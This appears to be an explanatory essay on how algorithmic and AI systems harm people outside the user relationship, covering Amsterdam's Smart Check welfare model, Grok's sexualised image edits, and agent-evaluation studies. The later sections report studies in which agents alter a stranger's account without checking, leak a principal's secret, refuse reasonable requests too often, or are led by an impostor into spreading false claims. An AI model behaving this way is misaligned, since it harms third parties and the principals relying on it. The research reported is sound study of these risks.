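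Suppose the city had adjusted the first model so that it wrongly flagged 137 of every 1,000 non-Dutch people, the same as for Dutch people, while still catching everyone it had caught before. The false positive shares would be equal, but the gap in the false discovery rate would grow from about 6 percentage points to about 12, since 28 percent of flags on non-Dutch people and 40 percent of flags on Dutch people would be mistakes. Only 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch people had nothing to investigate, so 34 percent of them would still be wrongly flagged, compared with 26 percent of the equivalent Dutch group. To equalise those rates, the city would have to cut the number of wrongly flagged non-Dutch people to 104 per 1,000, which would make the false positive shares unequal again.

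The conflict arises because the two groups contain different shares of people with something to investigate. No adjustment to the model can remove it, although better accuracy would make all the gaps matter less. The difference between the groups is also uncertain, because it is based on the judgement of city staff.

An applicant who filled in her form correctly would probably care most about the false positive rate, the chance that the city will investigate someone like her needlessly. The city's measure describes the burden on her whole group, including people the city had good reason to investigate.

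### Reweighting the data

To correct the bias, the city gave some of the old cases more weight in training and others less. A standard version of this technique is called *reweighting*. Suppose the data hold 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and staff had judged 40 of the Western applicants and 60 of the non-Western applicants worth investigating. If nationality made no difference, there would be 50 in each group. The developer therefore gives each of those 40 Western applicants a weight of 50/40 = 1.25 and each of those 60 non-Western applicants a weight of 50/60 = 0.83. Among the applicants judged not worth investigating, the Western ones get 0.83 and the non-Western ones get 1.25. The weighted share judged worth investigating is then the same in both groups, so data that hint at nationality are less useful to the model as a warning sign.

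In Amsterdam's test, this gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrongful flags. The model also appeared to be 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests.

The correction covered only nationality. Men were still more likely to be wrongly flagged. Full-time parents had already been at a disadvantage compared with people without children, and the gap widened. The city did not notice because it never tested for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom who advised the city informally, had warned officials about this kind of problem, writing that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

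### What the recipients' council objected to

The Participation Council had up to 15 members, including welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, and advised the city on work and welfare. City staff presented Smart Check to it in late 2021 and held two more meetings. Anke van der Vliet, who had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, remembered that the members wanted to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?"

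In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop the experiment. Lina Goelzer's account on Openresearch.amsterdam, where the city publishes research, lists its reasons. The council objected to bias, since the model then used the applicant's year of birth. Its other objections would have applied to an unbiased model too. It thought it disproportionate to process everyone's personal data to find a few irregular applications, and it objected to the city using algorithms on residents without democratic control. It wrote that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent and that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

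The 3 percent is plausible. Caseworkers flagged about 7 percent of cases, and more than half of the investigations found nothing.

The city removed age and some other variables and carried on. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported the project. He said there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system and that its members feared another scandal. Officials responded to the complaint about proportionality by saying that staff already checked every application and that a more accurate model would subject fewer honest people to an investigation.

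That answer is reasonable if the only choice is between two ways of selecting people to investigate. But the council was questioning how much the city should investigate at all, and a better model can't resolve that question. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the cost of living, recipients' duty to document every change in their lives, and officials' distrust of them.

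Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* now presents Smart Check as an example of participation and says the council gave "valuable input". The council's input led the city to change the list of variables. The guidelines mention that the city later discontinued the algorithm, but not that the council had asked it to do so before the pilot. This fits Pandey and Saxena's argument that agencies record suggestions more easily than demands to stop.

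Elected politicians had little more say at first. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, said that she and her colleagues heard about Smart Check in March 2023, when the city had already worked on it for years and planned to start the pilot that month.

### The pilot

The pilot ran from spring to late summer 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time, a flag could lead to a real investigation.

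The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and it was barely better at finding applications worth investigating. The bias had also changed direction. Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than other applicants.

The extra flags probably arose because more than half of the cases in the training data were worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent in practice. If a score of 0.56 means a 56 percent chance that a case is worth investigating when half of all cases are, the same evidence means only about a 9 percent chance when 7 percent are. The city could have raised the threshold to flag fewer people. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

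One possibility is chance. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 72 of the men and 88 of the women. That is 22 percent more women than men, but a gap at least this large would occur almost one time in five even if the model treated men and women alike. With twice as many wrongful flags in each group, it would occur about one time in 20. A trial of this size can detect a large bias but can't rule out a moderate one, especially for smaller groups such as migrant women.

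The investigators could also have produced some of the pattern, because a flag counts as wrong when staff find nothing to investigate. Suppose the model flags 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch people, and 30 in each group have a real problem. If staff are stricter with the non-Dutch group and count ten harmless irregularities as problems, the records will show 70 wrong flags for the Dutch group and 60 for the non-Dutch group. Staff bias against non-Dutch people would then make the model look biased against Dutch people. Nobody has shown that this happened in the pilot, but the caseworkers' earlier results had the same pattern, and city research published in October 2023 found discrimination and racism within the municipal organisation.

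Accounts of the pilot conflict on some important points. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications as the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The register's description fits the second version better, since staff checked a label that the model had already assigned. Goelzer writes that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method" and produced fewer false positives, but the reporters found the opposite. Lighthouse Reports gives more detail and has published its data, so its version seems more reliable. Still, both comparisons rely on earlier figures, because there was no group of applications that caseworkers screened during the same months. The city could have randomly assigned half of the applications to caseworkers, much as Larimer County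 did when it tested its child welfare score.

### Why the city stopped

In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to end the project because the benefit was too uncertain to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council he was stopping the pilot. He had made it a condition that the city could be certain of preventing unwanted discrimination, but the city's bias analysis was inconclusive. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot whose algorithm "contained enormous bias". The council agreed with the decision in April 2024.

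De Koning and others on the team had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city estimated that it had already spent 500,000 euros on the project, plus 35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker recalled talking with a colleague about hiring people to contact residents instead. At a hypothetical but plausible cost of 80,000 euros a year, the money would have paid one employee for more than six years.

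The Participation Council no longer exists. In December 2023, the city's executive proposed withdrawing its ordinance, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024). The present advisory council has up to twelve seats, and Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025) reserves at least six of them for clients or representatives of their organisations.

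### The case for not building

Eric Baumer and Six Silberman argued in *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* (2011) that HCI researchers should be willing to conclude that a situation does not call for new technology. The three questions they suggested would all have been useful in Amsterdam in 2019.

The first question is whether a low-tech approach would work as well. Some investigations of applications end with a request to correct the paperwork. A clearer form, or a phone call about a missing bank statement, might prevent some of these investigations without a risk score.

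The second is whether the technology would do more harm than the problem it addresses. The city could estimate its savings, but the harm of an unnecessary home visit is much harder to include in the same calculation.

The third question is whether the technology solves the actual problem or a version of it that suits a computer. Smart Check predicted whether city staff would consider an application worth investigating, while welfare recipients were worried about having enough to live on. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such an algorithm would also need personal data and make mistakes, but someone flagged by mistake would get an unnecessary letter offering help.

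*Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, makes a broader argument. It concerns systems that use machine learning to predict an outcome for an individual and then base a decision on the prediction. After reviewing 387 reports, articles and web pages, the researchers chose eight important systems, including Allegheny's child welfare tool, and found that seven objections applied to all of them:

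- A good prediction does not necessarily lead to a good decision.
- The outcome in the data differs from the one that matters.
- The people in the training data differ from those the system will judge.
- Many social outcomes are hard to predict at all.
- Technical corrections can't remove the differences between groups.
- People have no effective way to contest the result.
- People may change their behaviour to get a better score.

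They conclude that developers should have to show that such a system is not harmful, since redesigning it does not easily avoid these problems.

Amsterdam's experience supports several of the objections. The label reflected staff judgements instead of established errors, the training cases were unlike ordinary applications, and reweighting for nationality did not make the model fair in the pilot. The objection about predictability is weaker here because an application is already correct or incorrect when the model scores it, although De Zwart said the city was trying to judge future behaviour that it could not predict. An investigator can often find out whether an application is correct, while nobody can check today whether a child will enter foster care in two years.

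The pilot also leaves open whether such a model could work. The city could have raised the threshold, trained the model on more typical cases and run a larger trial, so an engineer might reasonably see the pilot as a first attempt. The Participation Council's objection would still apply if a second attempt succeeded, because it concerned what the city may do with people's data to catch a small number of wrong applications. Politicians can decide that before anyone writes code, and doing so would have saved Amsterdam several years.

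Others want to settle the question by law. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews government systems, would allow the profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions. Amnesty International wants governments to stop using risk-profiling algorithms now, with a ban to follow (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*).

### Caseworkers are biased too

When Amsterdam abandoned the model, it went back to using caseworkers, who the city's own measurements showed wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated and told the reporters her group had always said so.

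This is a strong reply to anyone who objects to Smart Check only because it was biased. In Allegheny County, workers' decisions had a smaller racial gap than the tool alone would have produced, but that result may not hold elsewhere. A city can also test a model on thousands of old cases in an afternoon and switch it off if the results are bad, which it can't do with its staff.

It is a weaker reply to the Participation Council, which had not defended the caseworkers. The council could consistently want the city to drop the model and investigate fewer people. The two kinds of bias also differ in practice. Caseworkers vary, so one might pass a woman whom another would flag. A model applies the same mistake to everyone with similar data, although this consistency makes the mistake easier to find.

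The most useful part of the project was its bias test of staff, which the city could have repeated every year. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the city council from about mid-2024, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent bias, because everyone has some. He added that a second employee checks each decision and that the city planned a pilot that would add random checks to those based on suspicion.

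Random checks would help because the city otherwise learns little about people whom nobody suspects. If staff investigate mostly women, they will find mostly women's mistakes. But if 3 percent of applications are fraudulent, checking 1,000 at random would inconvenience about 970 honest people and find about 30 cases, which is too few to compare many groups. The city could reduce the burden by checking only documents it already holds, without home visits.

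### What the pilot measured for applicants

The pilot aimed to find more unlawful applications, reduce the proportion of false positives, reduce bias, and make the process more transparent and explainable. The second and third goals directly concern harm to applicants, whereas DHS judged Robodebt by completed reviews and savings. Because the city counted wrongful flags by group, it could see that the pilot had gone wrong and stop it after a few months.

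A count of wrongful flags doesn't show how much each one harmed the applicant, though. One applicant may have had to send a bank statement, while another may have had an investigator look through her bedroom and waited an extra month for money to pay the rent. The pilot's four goals did not cover how long payments took, whether applicants gave up, or whether someone with a wrong label could get it corrected. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, feared that officials would hide behind "digital walls", and the goals did not include checking whether they did.

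The goal of transparency also mainly served staff and people who knew where to look. The public register describes the model, but an applicant would need to know it exists. In September 2025, two years after the pilot ended, the entry marked Smart Check as out of use but still described it as better than a member of staff at identifying applications worth investigating. The entry did not mention that the pilot had gone badly.

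The city's other sources of information would not have filled these gaps. From 2021 to 2023, it received 301 complaints about how welfare staff treated people. Since 2020, it had recorded only four whose subject description included the word "discrimination". That count is not a reliable measure of how many people experienced discrimination, because applicants can't see whether the city investigates people of other backgrounds less often.

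Satisfaction surveys are somewhat more informative. In 2023, people rated the handling of welfare applications 8 out of 10 on average, but most rejected applicants gave it a failing mark. Neither figure separates out the people whom investigators had cleared, who may have had a miserable few weeks before receiving their benefit. The city could have phoned them and asked how long the money took to arrive, what staff had wanted to see, and whether they would apply again if they needed to.

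## Altered photographs and AI assistants: people who never took part

Amsterdam could have phoned the applicants it had wrongly flagged, because it had their details from their applications. A person in an altered photograph may never have dealt with the company whose software altered it. From December 29, 2025, users of the social network X could ask Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs. Within days, they had used it to make sexualised pictures of a great many real people, including children, without their consent.

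### A picture and a sentence

SpaceDaily reports that a user could have Grok alter an online picture of a real person with a short instruction, such as one to show a woman in a bikini. Grok then posted the new picture on X.

The person in the photograph had no part in this exchange. Somebody could use her picture without her permission, even if she had no X account. If she saw the altered picture or heard about it, she could report it to X. The British communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), also refers adults to a helpline for intimate images and under-18s to a service for reporting pictures of themselves. She can use these options only after the altered picture exists, when other people may already have copied it.

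The feature worked well for its users, who asked for a picture, got it and could see immediately whether it was what they wanted. A usability test would have found little to fix. Grok made about 4.6 million images in 11 days, and anyone judging the launch by activity figures might have called it a success.

Grok harmed people by producing the altered photographs its users asked for, whereas Robodebt and the face recognition searches harmed people through mistakes about them. Better image software would have made the harm from Grok worse, because a more convincing fake does more damage.

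### How many images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 of the images. It used AI to help classify them and found that 12,995, or 65 percent, were sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. If the same share applied to all 4.6 million images, about 3 million would be sexualised. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the rate as 190 a minute. CCDH estimated that about 23,000 of the sexualised images showed children.

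The sample is large enough to make the total fairly precise, but the figure for children is less precise because it rests on only about 100 images. Sampling error alone could put the true number between roughly 18,000 and 28,000, and the software may also have misjudged some people's ages. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats a central estimate as a minimum and assumes that every image met the legal definition.

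The New York Times (2026) made its own cautious estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. That is close to CCDH's figure for women alone, almost two million, as reported in The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Neither count shows how many people were affected, because one woman may appear in a single image or in hundreds. Software also can't tell from a picture whether the person in it agreed.

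### What the company changed

X limited the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical restrictions on January 14. The payment rule reduced the number of people who could make these requests, but it did not protect women whose pictures paying users chose. According to Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026), xAI said the later restrictions on image editing covered all Grok users. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app still altered pictures in this way. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found such images still on Grok's platform.

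The people who typed the requests are to blame, and since February 6, 2026 it has been a crime in Britain to create such an image or ask for one. But xAI is also responsible, because it could stop all the requests at once, whereas the police would have to trace each user separately.

It would be hard to make an exception for people who consent. A checkbox labelled "I have permission to use this picture" relies on the user to speak for the person pictured, and a user who means harm will tick it. Refusing every sexualised edit of a real person's photograph would also stop adults from making such edits to pictures of themselves, but that seems a small loss compared with the harm the refusals would prevent.

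### Who the regulators protect

Ofcom opened an investigation into X on January 12, and the European Commission opened its own on January 26. India, Malaysia and the United States also began investigations, and several countries banned Grok. In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok using their own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the British case was still open in October, with no findings. Ofcom had discovered that users who had not been verified as adults could sometimes see pornography on X. After X fixed this, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, which include intimate images made without consent. The only fix that Ofcom has reported protects children who use X and was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

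Vergnolle found a similar emphasis in the risk reports that X must write under the EU's Digital Services Act. None of the three annual reports assessed Grok, and their discussion of protecting minors was mostly about checking users' ages and controlling minors' access to the platform. An age check at sign-up does not protect a fourteen-year-old whose photograph an adult uploads.

British law also has a gap. The Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services and pornography. Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app, where a user may deal only with the chatbot. The person pictured may be even worse off there, since she is less likely to find out about an image nobody has posted. In February the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, began examining whether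 X and xAI had used personal data lawfully and had built adequate safeguards into Grok. Those questions apply to a person's photograph whether or not she uses X.

The EU has since added a rule about the tools themselves. European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announces that the AI Act now bans systems that generate intimate images without consent or images of child sexual abuse. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026. Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reports that it covers systems built for this purpose and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent it. The second category matters for Grok, which has many other uses. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives abuse detection as an example of a suitable safeguard.

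*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the biggest nudifier websites were still online on the first day of the ban, and that outsiders could not verify their safeguards. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule when it had yet to enforce the existing ones. On December 3, she was still waiting for the result of the Commission's investigation into X.

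### Described, recorded or acted upon

Most people who use an AI assistant mean no harm to anyone, but they still involve others. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants designed for one user and identified 118 distinct risks that arose when other people became involved. Someone who does not operate the assistant can become involved in three ways.

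A user's files may describe people who don't use the assistant. Suppose a man asks his assistant to plan a family visit from his email. His sister has written to him about a hospital appointment, and a cousin has asked whether she is back at work yet. The assistant could work out that she is ill and mention it in a message to the whole family. The sister trusted her brother with the news of her appointment, and the cousin knew she had been off work, but neither of them told the whole family.

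A device may also record people who do not use it. Note-taking assistants record everyone in a meeting, and wearable ones can pick up nearby conversations. Headsets with cameras can film colleagues and passers-by.

Finally, what the assistant produces or does may affect her. An assistant that gathers information for one employee can take up the time of several others with its questions. In one study, someone posing as an agent's owner got it to spread false claims about another person.

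The review lists 123 roles that people other than the main user played. It classes only 23 of them as indirect, but counting just those could understate the share of non-users. Another 41 roles are classed as direct because the people received or answered something that came through an assistant, and some of these people, such as a supplier who gets an email from a customer's assistant, have not chosen to use it. If all 41 count as non-users, the total is 64 of 123, or just over half. These figures cover what researchers have written about, so they do not show how often people play these roles in practice.

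Researchers had tested a remedy for only 32 of the 118 risks. Some of the remedies leave the decision with the user. For example, one headset system crops its camera images to remove things it does not need, then asks the wearer to approve sending them to an outside server, even though the images may show somebody else. Chen and colleagues list proposals that would give bystanders more control, such as a visible sign that a device is recording and a way to opt out.

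### Agents with a log but no complaints desk

An AI agent can edit a shared file, send a message or cancel a booking, often without anyone watching each step. If it cancels the wrong passenger's flight, that passenger may not find out until they get to the airport.

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined what developers and researchers publicly disclose about controlling such actions. They collected 63 documents, of which 46 were research papers and the rest were mostly technical documentation and guidance. One researcher recorded whether each document clearly described certain features.

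| What the document describes | Clearly | Partly |
|---|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 |
| Records of what it did | 37 | 23 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 |
| A pause before an important action | 6 | 40 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 | 36 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 |
| A way to challenge an action and get a review | 1 | 28 |

Nearly half of the documents acknowledged effects on third parties, but only one clearly described how someone could object. That document, the earlier framework for contestable AI by Alfrink and colleagues, does not describe an agent. Shi and DiFranzo did not count how many documents provided for notifying third parties of an action, but they report that the documents acknowledging these effects rarely included notice or a way to challenge them.

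These numbers don't show that the agents in use lack such procedures. Someone writing a paper on how well an agent edits software has little reason to describe a complaints process, and a company may keep its procedures private. The researchers also chose documents with plenty of technical detail, and no second person checked the coding. Still, a stranger harmed by an agent can use only the procedures she can find, so the public record matters more to her than to the agent's owner.

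Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each important action an identifier that the affected person can quote. She would need to know what had happened to her booking, who was responsible and how to get it corrected, but she would not need to see the whole log, which might contain the user's private data. This only works if someone tells her the identifier, and the agent may not know how to reach her.

### Two customers with the same name

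A retail experiment shows how an agent can harm somebody the user has never heard of, and how changing one tool can prevent it. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted a well-known test in which an agent plays a customer service representative. When a simulated customer asks to change an order, for example, the agent finds the account by name and zip code, then makes the change.

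In the original test, no two customers share both a name and a zip code. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 tasks and ran them with 13 AI models. When the lookup tool found two matching accounts, it returned only the first and gave no sign that there was another. If the added customer's account came first, the models changed that account or used its payment method in about a quarter of the conversations, usually without questioning whether they had the right person.

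The researchers then tried three other lookups. The table shows the results when the simulated customer knew the right street address and would give it if asked. Each row except the last averages cases in which the other customer's account came first and cases in which it came second. In the last row, the order makes no difference.

| What the lookup does | Wrong account changed | Other customer's data revealed | Task completed |
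|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the first match | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Returns every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Returns every match with part of the street hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Asks for a street and returns only the account that matches it | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

When there was no second customer, the agents completed 66 percent of the tasks, so the street check required little more of the user than answering one more question.

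When part of the street was hidden, agents read the options aloud to find the right account, and in nearly two-thirds of the eligible conversations they named the other customer's street. The table leaves out this side effect. The system had shown agents both records and relied on their discretion, whereas with the street check they had nothing to disclose.

The zeros in the last row follow from the design, as long as the user is honest and knows the address. A fraudster who knew the other customer's street could get into her account, so a real shop would also have to verify identity. Someone who had moved and forgotten which address the shop had might be locked out of his own account.

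Two of the newest models still changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five, so waiting for better models may not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues explain why. Suppose an agent cancels a reservation without asking in 95 percent of cases when only one Sophia Silva has a booking. If its tools return exactly the same information when there are two, it cannot tell the two situations apart, so it will also cancel without asking in 95 percent of those cases. An instruction to be more careful could lower both rates, but they would still be equal.

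In a separate set of tasks, the researchers let the search show that a second match existed, and the three newest models they tested never acted without asking. When the search returned only the first match, those models acted at least 93 percent of the time.

The experiment does not show how often this happens in real shops. The researchers created the duplicate customers, and few of the real lookup tools they examined return only one match. But about two in five of the tools that limit their results do not indicate that there are more matches.

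The user gained nothing when the agent cancelled a stranger's order, so a better lookup served them both. With Grok, the user wanted the harmful result, so asking the user another question would not have helped.

### Whose side is the agent on?

Many cases lie between these two. An agent may bargain with a seller or argue with a call centre for its user, while the person at the other end wants something different. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, call the user the *principal* and the other person the *counterparty*. They argue that an assistant's usual tendency to help whoever is talking to it becomes a fault in these cases.

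In their example, a woman is asking 15,000 dollars for a used car but would accept 12,000. She tells her agent to keep that minimum secret. When a buyer asks for the lowest price she would take, the agent tells him, which helps him but fails the seller, its principal.

Li and Shi built a test of 75 such situations. An agent can fail by revealing a secret or giving in to pressure, or by refusing reasonable requests from its own principal. Of the 13 models they compared, nine failed in fewer than 20 percent of trials and three failed in more than half. Those three mostly failed by refusing too much. Instructions and extra training could reduce one kind of failure but usually increased the other.

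The test treats the counterparty mainly as a source of pressure. One of its six categories covers other people's secrets, such as the names of witnesses to an incident, but the definition of success doesn't require the agent to treat the buyer honestly. Suppose the seller had also told her agent not to mention that the brakes were failing. Hiding that could kill somebody, unlike hiding her minimum price, which is ordinary bargaining, but an agent that did both would still count as perfectly loyal.

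Developers have started to write rules about this. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. This seems sensible, and it would let the agent keep the minimum price secret but not lie about the brakes. The constitution also lists harm to third parties among the costs a model should weigh before it helps.

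However, such a rule works only if the model detects that somebody else is at risk. The retail agents would still have cancelled the wrong order while following it. The rule also gives the other party no recourse when the model makes a mistake, since the buyer can't see the agent's instructions and may not know that he is dealing with software.

Limits on permission would be easier to enforce. Shi and DiFranzo point out that access to a shared calendar does not give an agent authority to cancel another person's meeting. A user can decide how hard to bargain over her own car, but she can't authorise a change to a stranger's account or photograph. The software around the agent could require approval for such actions from the person affected or someone responsible for protecting them. Requiring approval for every shared document would slow down a lot of office work, so it makes sense to reserve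 it for changes that are hard to reverse.

### People who don't use chatbots

An assistant can also serve people badly because they have never used it. Developers often improve assistants by asking users which of two answers they prefer, or by studying users' conversations. Chen and colleagues note that such training commonly combines all users' feedback into a single objective. People who have never used an assistant contribute no feedback, so the objective does not reflect their needs.

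An invented example shows how this can change a decision. In a town where 1,000 residents need help with housing benefit, 700 use the council's chatbot and 300 prefer to phone or visit. The council compares two ways of answering questions. One gives a short reply with a link to a form, and the other explains each step and offers an appointment.

| | Chatbot users | Non-users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
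| Prefer the short reply | 420 | 30 | 450 |
| Prefer the explanation | 280 | 270 | 550 |

The council can see only the first column, so it chooses the short reply with 60 percent support. Most residents would have preferred the explanation.

The service may then get worse even as its figures improve. If 100 of the dissatisfied users give up on the chatbot, 420 of the remaining 600, or 70 percent, will support the short reply. The council might conclude from this that it had chosen well and close the telephone line to save money. The people who had stayed away would then have to use a system adjusted for everyone else. Their position would resemble that of residents without internet access in a city that perfects its app for reporting local problems.

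This is an argument about how the effect could arise, and its size will vary. It should be small where users and non-users want similar things, as they may when looking up opening hours. The council could give more weight to users who resemble the missing residents, such as older people or those who seldom go online. That would only partly help, because an 80-year-old who likes chatbots may want different things from one who avoids them. Some non-users also object to the chatbot itself, so changing its answers won't satisfy them.

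### Putting the other person in the test

An ordinary evaluation could miss every harm described above. The simplest correction is to also test for harm to people who don't use the tool. For an image tool, testers could submit requests a hostile stranger might make about someone else's photograph and count how often the tool complies. High user satisfaction with the results would count against the product. Testers would have to try every way of accessing the tool, since the restrictions on X apparently did not stop the separate app from fulfilling such requests.

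Test data for an agent should include people the agent could confuse with the user or affect by mistake. Zhao and colleagues recommend scoring wrong changes, leaks and completed tasks together. If they had measured only wrong changes, the lookup that hid part of the street would have looked almost perfect. Tests also need ordinary, harmless requests, like those in Li and Shi's test, because otherwise an agent could get full marks by refusing to do anything.

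Evaluators also need to find out whether the affected person can get the problem fixed. They could ask volunteers to play the second customer, tell them only that an order has disappeared, and see how many can discover what happened and get the order restored. They should also record how long this takes and how many volunteers give up. They could run the same exercise with an altered photograph, using a picture made for the purpose and a volunteer without an X account.

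Recording devices need a different method, because bystanders may never learn that they have anything to complain about. Evaluators could have volunteers talk near the device, then check what it stored about them and whether their requests to delete it worked. Non-adopters are the hardest to reach through the product, because they don't appear in its logs. The council in the example would have to select people from its list of housing benefit claimants and contact them by post or telephone.
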